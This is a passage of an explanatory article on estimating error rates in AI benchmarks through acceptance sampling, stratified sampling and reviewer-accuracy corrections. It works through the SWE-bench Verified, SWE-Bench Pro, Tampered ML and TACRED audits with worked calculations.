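The acceptable rate is an error rate at which the benchmark should pass, and the unacceptable rate is a higher one at which it should fail. Because the decision depends on a sample, it can be wrong in two ways. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a benchmark whose error rate is at the acceptable level, and the consumer's risk is the chance of passing one whose error rate is at the unacceptable level. The chance that a benchmark which has passed is bad also depends on how common bad benchmarks are, so it is not the same as the consumer's risk.

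The simplest procedure is a single sampling plan. Reviewers check n items and accept the benchmark if they find at most c errors. With A for the acceptable rate and U for the unacceptable one, n and c must satisfy

P(X ≤ c when the true rate is A) ≥ 1 − producer's risk

P(X ≤ c when the true rate is U) ≤ consumer's risk

No formula gives n and c directly, so a program tries c = 0, then c = 1, and so on. For each c, it finds the smallest sample that meets the consumer's risk condition and checks whether that sample also meets the producer's risk condition. The first c that meets both conditions gives the smallest plan.

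For a batch of 1,000 items, the plans published by Klie and colleagues call for checking 428 items in the strict setting and 425 in the relaxed one, and both allow up to eight errors. The requirements of the two settings differ too much to give almost the same plan, so 425 looks like a misprint for 245. The published sizes also seem to assume consumer's risks of 5% and 10%, half the stated values. Solving the equations with the stated risks gives the following plans (author's own calculation).

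| | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | 1% | 2% |
| Unacceptable rate | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk | 1% | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | 10% | 20% |
| Plan for 1,000 items | 360 items, up to 7 errors | 175 items, up to 6 errors |
| Plan for a very large benchmark | 590 items, up to 12 errors | 226 items, up to 8 errors |

Benchmark size makes a noticeable difference here because the samples make up a large share of a 1,000-item benchmark, more than a third in the strict case.

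The gap between the acceptable and unacceptable error rates largely determines how many items reviewers need to check. *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026) presents free software that solves these equations. With an acceptable rate of 1%, an unacceptable rate of 5%, and risks of 2% and 15%, the software returns a plan that checks 144 items and allows up to four errors. That is well below the 226 items in the relaxed plan, even though both risks are lower, because 1% and 5% are easier to tell apart than 2% and 5%.

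A benchmark whose true error rate lies between the two limits may pass or fail. Statisticians plot the chance of passing against the true error rate on an operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that checks 52 items and passes the batch if no more than three have errors. With so few items, the plan reliably rejects only very bad batches. A batch with 3% errors passes 93% of the time, one with 5% passes 74% of the time, and one with 10% still passes 22% of the time.

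The next table compares three plans for auditing a large benchmark. The first passes the benchmark if 100 items show no errors, a rule that sounds rigorous and is easy to explain. The second checks 200 items and allows up to five errors. CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, takes this plan from an American industrial standard, using a batch of 5,000 and an acceptable error rate of 1%. The third is the relaxed plan. Each entry is the chance that the benchmark passes (author's own calculation).

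| True error rate | 100 items, no errors | 200 items, up to 5 errors | 226 items, up to 8 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2% | 13% | 79% | 96% |
| 3% | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 5% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 10% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The zero-error rule rejects a benchmark with 1% errors 63% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a benchmark would need an error rate of about 0.05%, or one flawed item in 2,000 (author's own calculation). Few benchmarks are likely to be that clean, so the rule mostly rejects good benchmarks or leads builders to explain away the one error they found. *Acceptance Sampling* attributes the popularity of such rules to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect batch.

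The customary sample of 200 items looks better in this table than in the earlier ones. It gives a wide interval around an estimated error rate, but a rule that allows up to five errors in the sample distinguishes a benchmark with 1% errors from one with 5% quite well. Builders who can review only 200 items would often do better to set such a rule before the review than to publish an error rate afterwards.

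### Stopping early

Reviewers can often reach the same decision with fewer items by using a double sampling plan, in which they check a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single and a double plan for a batch of 1,000 items. Under the single plan, reviewers check 134 items and accept the batch if they find at most three errors. Under the double plan, they start with 88 items. They accept the batch if they find at most one error, reject it if they find four or more, and check another 88 items if they find two or three. They then accept the batch if the two samples together contain at most four errors.

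Both plans pass a batch with 1% errors at least 96% of the time and a batch with 5% errors less than 8% of the time. The double plan requires checking about 106 items on average at 1% errors and 113 at 5%, compared with 134 for the single plan (author's own calculation). The double plan can require up to 176 items, so a builder needs reviewers available to check that many.

Sequential sampling allows a decision after every item. The usual method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, tracks the ratio of how likely the results are under one error rate to how likely they are under another. With the relaxed settings, those rates are 5% and 2%. The ratio starts at 1. Each flawed item multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each sound item multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. Reviewers reject the benchmark when the ratio reaches 16 and accept it when the ratio falls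 to 0.21. These limits are calculated from the two risks, as 0.80/0.05 and 0.20/0.95.

Reviewers who find no errors can then accept the benchmark after checking 51 items. Each error they find delays acceptance by about 30 items. Four errors within the first 32 items are enough to reject the benchmark (author's own calculation). Reviewers need to check the items in random order, because a run of bad items at the top of the file could otherwise lead them to reject a good benchmark.

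If the true rate lies between 2% and 5%, the ratio may stay between its limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to check no more items than the single plan requires and, if they reach that number, to apply that plan's limit on errors. They call this curtailment. They also move the stopping limits closer together so that reviewers can decide sooner.

The researchers tested the plans on two datasets whose errors others had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text, 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled as positive or negative, the error rate is 2.0%. They drew 1,000 random samples for each plan. Nearly all the plans rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time. IMDB mostly passed in the relaxed setting. Verdicts were split in the strict setting, where IMDB's error rate falls between the acceptable 1%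 and the unacceptable 3%.

The table shows the average number of items reviewed in the relaxed setting. The last two rows give the sample size needed for an exact 95% interval with a margin of two points. This size depends on the error rate the auditors expect.

| Method | CoNLL 2003 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 278 | 305 |
| Double plan, full second sample | 314 | 350 |
| Sequential plan without curtailment | 92 | 620 |
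| Sequential plan with curtailment | 98 | 155 |
| Confidence interval, expecting 2% errors | 288 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, expecting 5% errors | 443 | 501 |

Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can cut the number of items by up to 50% compared with confidence intervals. In the table, most of the saving comes from the curtailed sequential plan, which needed far fewer items than an interval for both datasets, and more than 50% fewer for the clearly bad CoNLL 2003. Compared with the interval that needed fewer items, a single plan saved few if any items for CoNLL 2003 and needed 45 more for IMDB. The comparison also depends on the two-point margin, since an interval with a three-point margin would need a much smaller sample.

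Early stopping makes the error rate harder to estimate. A sequential audit that rejects a benchmark does so just after a run of errors, so the share of flawed items in the sample tends to overstate the benchmark's true error rate. For double plans, Klie and colleagues adopt older textbook advice to always finish the first sample, even when the decision is already clear. Builders who want a rough estimate along with the verdict can do the same.

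After a failed audit, a builder can inspect every item and fix all the faults, as some offices do with their records. *Attribute Sampling Plans* calculates the effect for batches of 2,000, with a sample of 50 and up to two errors allowed. The average error rate after inspection never exceeds about 2.7%, whatever the original rate, because good batches have few errors and bad ones nearly always fail and get repaired. The number of items inspected is less predictable. In an example from NIST, inspectors check 52 items from each batch of 10,000 and allow up to three errors. If the true error rate is 3%, they check about 750 items per batch on average, but most batches require only 52 checks, while about one in 14 requires all 10,000.

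## Random samples, stratified samples and audits of failed items

The intervals in the previous section require every item to have the same chance of review, and many audits do not meet this requirement. Some cover only the first items in the file, or the ones the reviewers know how to judge. Others target items that strong models fail, which finds flaws efficiently but gives a misleading error rate for the whole benchmark.

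### Drawing a simple random sample

In a simple random sample of 200, every possible set of 200 items is equally likely to be chosen. Drawing one takes a few minutes. The auditor freezes the file that users will download, numbers the items and has a program shuffle the numbers. Reviewers then check the first 200 items in the shuffled order. If the team later gets money for more reviews, it can continue from the 201st item in that order, because the larger set is also a simple random sample.

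The program starts its shuffle from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same order. If an auditor chooses the seed in advance and publishes it, other people can repeat the draw. They can then confirm that nobody drew several samples and kept the one with the fewest errors.

Reviewers have to judge every item in the sample. If they replace a confusing item with the next one on the list, they will probably underestimate the error rate, since confusing items are more likely to have flaws. If reviewers can't decide whether some items are flawed, the auditor can report two rates, one counting those items as sound and the other counting them as flawed. With six flawed and eight undecided items among 200, the rate in the sample is between 3% and 7% (author's own calculation).

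The first 100 items in a file are a poor substitute for a random sample, because files often list items by subject, source or difficulty. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems in open-source Python software. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django, and that five of the 12 projects supply more than 80%. If a file lists the problems alphabetically by project, the first 100 are mostly Django problems and include none from the mathematics library sympy. An audit of those 100 would mainly measure how well Django's developers write bug reports and tests.

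Items chosen for convenience are usually short, self-contained and in a field the reviewers know. The benchmark's writers probably also found such items easier to get right, so an audit of them will tend to underestimate the benchmark's error rate.

Auditing an earlier draft can also mislead, because builders often change a benchmark after the audit. Many remove items that current models solve easily, to keep the benchmark difficult. Models seldom match a wrong answer key, so most of the removed items are sound. Suppose a draft has 2,000 items, 100 of them flawed, and the builders remove 1,000 easy items, ten of them flawed. The error rate rises from 5% in the draft to 9% in the release (author's own calculation).

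### Stratified samples and weights

A simple random sample can miss a small subject entirely. To prevent this, auditors can divide the benchmark into strata and draw a random sample from each. If they review the same fraction of every stratum, the share of flawed items in the combined sample estimates the overall error rate without adjustment. This estimate is usually a little more precise than one from a simple random sample, because the number of items from each stratum no longer varies by chance.

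Stratified sampling improves precision most when error rates differ widely between strata, so it helps to know what causes the errors. They may depend on how the items were made. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for coding tasks whose tests require a name, file path or exact message that the description omits. A third or more of the tasks had this fault in benchmarks that took their descriptions from release notes or language model summaries, but almost none did in benchmarks whose builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. An auditor of a benchmark that mixes such sources could treat each source as a stratum.

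Auditors may also review a larger fraction of some strata than of others, for example because they expect more flaws there. They then have to weight each stratum's flaw rate by its share of the benchmark, not its share of the sample. Statisticians call the method post-stratification when auditors apply such weights to a sample they did not draw separately from each stratum.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used post-stratification on a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper. The other is nearly identical, but a language model has added a flaw to the method. The model being tested sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it chooses the sounder design both times.

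Ninety-two people with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each pair contained an original design and a version with an added flaw. Validators first chose the better design without knowing which was the original. They then saw an explanation of the flaw and labeled the pair valid, ambiguous or invalid. A pair was valid if the flaw was real and made the original clearly better.

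Ebadian and colleagues deliberately concentrated on difficult items. They grouped the benchmark's items by how many of three strong models had answered them correctly. The last two columns of the table are the author's calculation. The contribution is the share of valid items multiplied by the stratum's share of the benchmark.

| Strong models correct | Items in benchmark | Reviewed | Valid | Share valid | Share of benchmark | Contribution |
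|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 290 | 79 | 52 | 66% | 15.6% | 10.3 points |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 | 74% | 12.3% | 9.2 points |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 | 94% | 20.2% | 18.9 points |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 | 93% | 51.8% | 48.0 points |
| Total | 1,858 | 210 | 166 | 79% | 100% | 86.4 points |

The raw result, 166 valid items out of 210, is 79%. That is too low as an estimate for the benchmark, because the validators reviewed 27% of the items that all three models failed but only 4% of those that all three solved. Adding up the contributions gives the weighted estimate of 86%. In symbols, the estimate is

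Σ (Nₛ/N) · rₛ

where Nₛ is the number of items in stratum s, N is the number in the whole benchmark, and rₛ is the share of reviewed items in the stratum that were valid. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

√( Σ (Nₛ/N)² · rₛ(1 − rₛ)/nₛ )

where nₛ is the number of items reviewed in the stratum. This comes to 2.5 points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. Ebadian and colleagues got almost the same interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers, which allows for similarities between items from one paper.

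Most of the uncertainty comes from the 963 items that all three models solved. This stratum contributes about 70% of the variance (the square of the standard error), and each of the other three contributes roughly a tenth. Reviewers checked 41 of the 963 items, so each reviewed item represents about 23 in the benchmark, compared with fewer than four for each of the 79 reviewed items that all the models failed. One more rejection among the 41 would have lowered the estimate by 1.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for one more among the 79. Reviewers rejected three of the 41, which gives an exact 95% interval of 1.5% to 20% for the share of the stratum's items that are not valid, or about 15 to 190 of the 963 (author's own calculation).

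The table below shows what the same 210 reviews could have achieved if the validators had divided them differently (author's own calculation). The last row uses statistician Jerzy Neyman's rule, which allocates reviews in proportion to Nₛ · √(rₛ(1 − rₛ)). Auditors can only approximate it because they have to guess the rates rₛ before the audit or estimate them from a small pilot.

| Division of the 210 reviews | None correct | One | Two | All three | Margin of error |
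|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual division | 79 | 43 | 47 | 41 | 4.9 points |
| Simple random sample | Left to chance | Left to chance | Left to chance | Left to chance | 4.6 points |
| Same fraction of each stratum | 33 | 26 | 42 | 109 | 4.4 points |
| Neyman's rule | 50 | 36 | 33 | 91 | 4.2 points |

The actual division was therefore slightly worse than an ordinary random sample for estimating overall validity, but better for learning about difficult items. The margin of error for the hardest stratum is about 10 points with 79 reviews, and would have been about 16 with 33. This suits the study's purpose, which Ebadian and colleagues describe as a stress test of the labels on the hardest items.

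A more serious limitation is that only 128 of the 210 reviewed items belong to the released benchmark. The other 82 came from a wider pool of papers, which the researchers chose to suit the validators' expertise. The weights correct for the excess of difficult items, but not for any other difference between these 82 items and the released ones. The estimate assumes, as Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge, that the reviewed items in each stratum are representative of the released items in it. The interval of 81% to 91% does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. Drawing items at random from each stratum of the release would have avoided the problem, but it would have been harder to find a qualified reviewer for every item.

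The validity rate also depends on the explanation that validators read before their verdict. In the blind comparison, they chose the original design for 123 of the 210 items. They preferred the tampered design for 73, but accepted 46 of those items as valid after reading the explanation. Some of these flaws may have been real but hard to spot, as intended, while the explanations may have persuaded validators to accept others that were doubtful.

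### The SWE-bench reviews

SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, gives a model a bug report or change request from a software project and asks it to change the code. The grader then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. Reusing these tests makes it easy to collect many realistic tasks, but the tests may check for behavior that isn't in the report or request.

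OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of 1,699 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench. The company recruited 93 developers, who first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that its engineers had labeled. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major fault.

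The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In one problem, the test required a warning with exact wording that the project's own developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems in all, so at least 31% must have been flagged for both faults (author's own calculation). It built the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many as possible of those that needed more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

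Because the 1,699 problems were a random sample, the 68.3% removal rate also applies to SWE-bench as a whole, with a margin of error of about two percentage points (author's own calculation). The filter was strict, since a single severe rating was enough to remove a problem. OpenAI accepted losing some good problems in exchange for more confidence in the rest.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated how many flaws remained. They found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, reviewed 40 of them and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Applying it also to problems that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%, and they concluded that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. This calculation assumes that problems solved by three or more submissions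 have no flaws, which nobody had checked.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 2024, none of the three developers who rated each of those problems had reported a severe fault.

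If the engineers' verdicts are right, at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4%, are flawed. The rate would be 88.8% if all 362 unreviewed problems were flawed too, and the audit doesn't rule that out. If 5% of those 362 are flawed, the overall rate is 20%, and if 20% are, it is 31% (author's own calculation). The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the engineers reviewed only problems where they expected to find flaws.

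Even the minimum of 16% is well above Brand and Denain's range, probably because the two teams differed in what they counted as a flaw or in how many flaws they noticed. Selection alone does not explain the gap. OpenAI's group of 138 was larger than the group of 85 and included problems that o3 sometimes solved, so its share of flaws should be lower. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the exact interval for 14 invalid problems in 40 ends at about 52% (author's own calculation).

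In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had screened all 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken.

The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis, and they counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

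Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so nobody checked whether it had missed broken ones. The filter did examine every task, so this audit leaves less unknown than the audit of SWE-bench Verified. Since the engineers confirmed 87% of the flagged tasks as broken, the filter may have flagged only fairly clear cases. If 5% of the 445 tasks are broken, the engineers' total rises from 34% to 37% (author's own calculation).

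### Which flaws the SWE-bench audits found

OpenAI sorted the faults in SWE-Bench Pro into four main categories. Two match categories in the February audit, which called overly strict tests "narrow tests" and underspecified prompts "wide tests."

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand one particular implementation, so other correct solutions fail. | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions. |
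| Underspecified prompt | The tests check for behaviour that the prompt omits and the solver cannot reasonably infer. | The prompt describes one bug, but the tests cover three. |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. | The task asks for a program that reads dates in five formats, but the tests try only one (invented). |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. | The prompt asks for one space, but the tests expect two. |

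The examples of strict tests and of the underspecified prompt come from SWE-bench Verified. The example with the spaces comes from SWE-Bench Pro, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Of the 138 audited problems in SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for unstated behaviour, and 5.1% had other faults. These faults affect at least 9.8%, 5.2% and 1.4% of all 500 problems (author's own calculation). Overly strict tests were also the most common fault in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a blog post by Faros AI, which sells an alternative way of scoring code.

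The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro, and agents chose it for 4.1%. This 5.3-point difference would account for most of the gap between the two totals. The February audit had no such category. The 2024 review asked developers to rate whether tests rejected valid solutions, but developers could report tests that accepted invalid solutions only in a free-text box.

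### What failed items reveal and conceal

Auditing failures is efficient because most common flaws make items harder to pass. Ding measured this effect on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which agents carry out a series of software changes, by comparing groups of code that compile together. Groups whose tests relied on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable groups failed in 48.4%. When Ding removed just one such name from the reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

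The validation study of *Tampered ML* supports this. Validators rejected 34% of the reviewed items that all three models had failed and 7% of those that all three had solved. If a team wants to repair as many items as possible with 100 reviews, it makes sense to start with the failed items.

Failed items also matter most for comparing strong models. If the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time of the February audit was 80.9%, so the flawed problems could have accounted for up to 82 of the roughly 95 failures (author's own calculation), leaving little room to measure further progress.

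In practice, flawed tasks did not set a strict ceiling on scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and it suspects the model had seen the solutions in training. Such flawed items won't appear on a list of failures if the models used to make the list have memorized the answers.

SWE-Bench Pro shows the effect on a larger scale. The best pass rate on its public tasks reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731. The engineers' review left 482 tasks that were not broken, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, all of which an audit of only its failures would have missed. Tests with low coverage can explain up to about 69 of these passes, because they let incomplete work through. The remaining 36 or so tasks had faults that should have made them harder to pass (author's own calculation). Either those faults could be overcome or the model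 had information about what the hidden tests required.

An audit of failed items also misses graders that accept wrong answers, since a wrong answer that passes is recorded as a success. To find this fault, reviewers have to check whether the responses that passed were correct. In SWE-bench Verified, o3 consistently solved the 362 problems that weren't reviewed. Their tests evidently accept o3's solutions, so overly strict tests are probably uncommon among them, but the audit doesn't show whether those solutions were right.

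Even when a flaw makes an item harder, many flawed items can be among the successes, because there are more successes than failures. Applying the rejection rates in *Tampered ML* to the whole benchmark gives about 250 invalid items. Only about 100 of these are among the 290 items that all three models failed, and about 70 are among the 963 that all three solved (author's own calculation). Reviewing all 290 failures would therefore find the most flaws per hour of work but miss about 60% of the invalid items.

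Auditing only one model's failures also biases scores toward that model if builders delete the flawed items they find. Suppose models A and B each pass 900 of 1,000 items. Auditors check only model A's failures, find 30 flawed items and delete them. Model B had passed 20 of those 30. Model A now scores 92.8% and model B 90.7% (author's own calculation), although neither model has changed. Pooling the failures of several models from different developers reduces this bias. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores instead of deleting the faulty problems, so its choice of o3 did not distort later rankings in this way.

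Auditors can keep most of the efficiency of a targeted audit and still estimate the overall error rate if they also review a random sample of the remaining items. For SWE-bench Verified, this would mean reviewing all 138 problems as one stratum and a random sample of, say, 100 of the other 362. If reviewers found five flawed problems in those 100, the exact interval would be 6 to 41 flawed problems among the 362. Adding the 82 already known would put the benchmark's error rate between about 18% and 25% (author's own calculation), compared with between 16% and 89% without the sample. Reviewers of the additional 100 should see a passing response next to each problem, because passing responses can reveal overly lenient tests.

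Outsiders could draw this extra sample themselves, but they could not easily combine it with OpenAI's results. The company released all its ratings from 2024. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that it published the findings of the two 2026 audits but not the labels for individual tasks. Another team would have to review the 138 problems again to learn which 82 were flawed.

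## How reviewers' mistakes change the measured error rate

The intervals and sampling plans in the previous sections assume that reviewers are always right, but reviewers pass some flawed items and flag some sound ones. Because most benchmark items are sound, even a careful reviewer can flag more sound items than flawed ones.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of flawed items they flag, and their specificity is the share of sound items they pass. Both terms come from medical testing, where a test can miss sick patients and wrongly identify healthy ones as sick.

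Let p be the true error rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The reviewer flags a share Se of the flawed items and a share 1 − Sp of the sound ones, so the observed rate q is

q = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives q = (1 − Sp) + p · (Se + Sp − 1), and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is undefined for a reviewer who flags items at random, because Se + Sp is then 1 and the denominator is zero.

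Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items are flawed, and a reviewer has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%. A sample of 200 contains about six flawed items, and the reviewer flags about four of them. The reviewer also flags 3% of the 194 sound items, or about six. The measured error rate is therefore ten in 200, or 5%, and about six of the ten flagged items are false alarms. A builder who changes all ten may introduce errors into those six sound items.

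The table shows what the same reviewer would report for other benchmarks (author's own calculation).

| True error rate | Flags in 200 items | False alarms among them | Flaws missed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 1% | 7.3 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 3.7% |
| 3% | 10.0 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 19.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 9.7% |
| 20% | 32.8 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 16.4% |

For this reviewer, false alarms and missed flaws cancel out when about 9% of items are actually flawed. The measured error rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

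A larger sample doesn't remove the bias from the reviewer's mistakes. With 2,000 items, the reviewer flags about 100, and the exact 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 6%, which excludes the true rate of 3%. The interval for ten flags in 200 items is wider, 2.4% to 9.0%, and includes the true rate (author's own calculation).

The formula corrects the observed error rate if the auditor knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. For an observed rate of 5%, it gives 0.02/0.67, or 3%. Applying it to both ends of the interval for 200 items widens the interval to 0% to 9%. When flaws are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The corrected rate is zero if the specificity is 95% and 5.8% if it is 99%. Sensitivity matters less, because raising it from 50% to 90% lowers the estimate only from 4.3% to 2.3% (author's own calculation).

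### Measuring reviewers with known answers

Auditors can measure both quantities by mixing control items, whose status they already know, into the reviewers' queue without marking them. Some have planted flaws, such as a changed answer key or a deleted assumption. Several experts have already solved and confirmed the rest.

Estimating a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity precisely takes many control items. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted flaws, the exact interval for the sensitivity runs from 55% to 82%. If the reviewer wrongly flags three of 100 sound controls, the specificity may be anywhere from 91.5% to 99.4%. In the example above, the uncertainty in specificity alone would put the corrected error rate anywhere between 0% and about 6% (author's own calculation). Auditors who expect few flaws should therefore include more sound controls than planted flaws.

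In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers relabel TACRED, the dataset about people and organisations. One sentence in five was a control, taken from about 2,000 that the researchers had labeled by hand. They accepted work only from people who labeled more than 80% of the controls correctly, which excluded about a tenth of the workers. An auditor could also use workers' answers to the controls to correct a measured error rate. Few dataset builders have such records. Klie and colleagues found control questions in only 28 of the papers they surveyed, about 9% of those with human annotation.

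Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, which already got past the item's writer. Auditors can avoid this problem by having a more careful panel recheck part of the work. Suppose a reviewer goes through 500 items and flags 25. The panel checks all 25 and confirms ten. It also checks a random 100 of the 475 items that the reviewer passed, and finds one flaw. That suggests about five flaws among the 475, which together with the ten confirmed flaws gives an error rate of 3%. The estimate is rough, because with one flaw found in 100, the 475 could contain anywhere from almost none to 26, and the overall rate could be between 2% and 7% (author's own calculation).

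### The TACRED estimate

TACRED contains 106,264 sentences, each with two marked phrases, such as "William Shakespeare" and "England". A label gives the relation between the phrases, such as country of birth, or indicates that there is none. Crowd workers chose most of the labels. One of the dataset's builders examined 300 sentences and found 20 errors, which gave the builders' estimated error rate of 6.7%.

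Three years later, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, rechecked every sentence in the dataset's development and test sets that at least half of 49 models got wrong. Two annotators with linguistic training relabeled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. They changed 49.9% of the selected labels in the test set and 52.1% in the development set.

The figure of about 50% describes only hard sentences. Alt and colleagues also relabeled a control group of sentences that most models had classified correctly, and changed only 8% to 9% of those labels. The control group doesn't represent the whole dataset either, because the researchers drew up to 20 sentences for each kind of label. The label "no relation" covers 79% of the test set but only 20 of the 427 control sentences drawn from it, and the annotators changed none of those 20 labels.

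Stoica and colleagues relabeled the full dataset, and their labels differed from the original ones in 23.9% of sentences. Three quarters of the changes replaced "no relation" with a relation.

Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors at that rate, and the builders' reviewer found only 20. If that reviewer raised no false alarms and used the same definition of an error, their sensitivity was about 28% (author's own calculation).

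However, the two reviews used different definitions. Stoica and colleagues found the original guidelines ambiguous in places and rewrote them. They labeled an organisation as located in a city if it had any office there, whereas the old rule required its headquarters to be there. They also created an identity relation for sentences in which both phrases refer to the same person, as in "Holly showed off her jewelry". Such sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED. Many of the original labels were therefore wrong only under the new rules, which the workers did not have when they chose the labels.

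If all the identity sentences changed label, they account for almost half of the changes, and without them the rate falls to about 12%. Even at 12%, a sample of 300 would contain 20 or fewer errors less than 1% of the time. A broader definition of a flaw would also count the nearly 14,800 sentences that Stoica and colleagues deleted because they were not in English or their marked phrases were ambiguous. If the 23.9% applies to the 91,467 sentences that remained, including the deleted ones raises the rate to about 34% (author's own calculation).

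TACRED's restricted list of label options may also have hidden errors from its reviewer. Stoica and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen sentences and found that about 5% contained a phrase tagged with the wrong type, such as a law center tagged as a person. Crowd workers saw only relations that fit the tagged types, so they could not choose the right relation for these sentences. An auditor who accepts the same list could approve a wrong label because it is the best option available.

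### Why 97% agreement can mean little

Auditors rarely know their reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, so they often report the percentage of items on which reviewers agree. That percentage is nearly useless when flaws are rare. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write 16,669 benchmark items and asked two people to review a stratified sample of 150. The reviewers agreed about whether an item had a fatal flaw on 97.3% of the 146 items they both completed.

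That is 142 items. Five items were flagged by at least one reviewer, so the two reviewers must have agreed on a flaw in only one of them. On the other four, one reviewer saw a fatal flaw and the other did not.

Krippendorff's alpha, which the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff devised, takes account of how much agreement chance would produce. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from the pool of all verdicts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

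Here D_o is 4/146, or 2.74%. The pool contains 292 verdicts. The item that both reviewers flagged contributes two flags and the other four contribute one each, which makes six flags and 286 passes. The chance that two random verdicts differ is

D_e = 2 · 6 · 286 / (292 · 291) = 4.04%

Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.74/4.04, or 0.32, the value that Zheng and colleagues report. Two verdicts drawn at random would agree 96% of the time, so 97.3% agreement is only slightly better than chance (author's own calculation).

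Krippendorff considers labels reliable from an alpha of 0.8 and suitable for tentative conclusions from 0.667. Klie and colleagues point out that such limits are arbitrary. Alpha is also unstable with so few flags. If the reviewers had agreed on two of the five flagged items, alpha would have been 0.56, and if they had agreed on none, −0.01 (author's own calculation). Auditors should publish the four counts behind alpha: the number of items flagged by both reviewers, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

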